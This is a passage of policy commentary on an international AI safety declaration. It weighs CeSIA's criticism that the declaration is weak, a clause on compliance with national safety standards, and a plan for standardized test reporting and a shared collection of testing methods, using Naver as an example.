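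The declaration sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as weak. One clause, which commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, could be stronger than it looks. It reinforces an existing duty in the European Union, which already has the Code, but requires nothing in countries that have no such standards.

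The most practical help for a company like Naver would be the plan to publish test results in a standard format and build a shared public collection of testing methods. Common tests would supply some of the knowledge that recipients often lack and make companies' results easier to compare. But the text describes only what the collection "could" contain and doesn't name anyone to run or pay for it.
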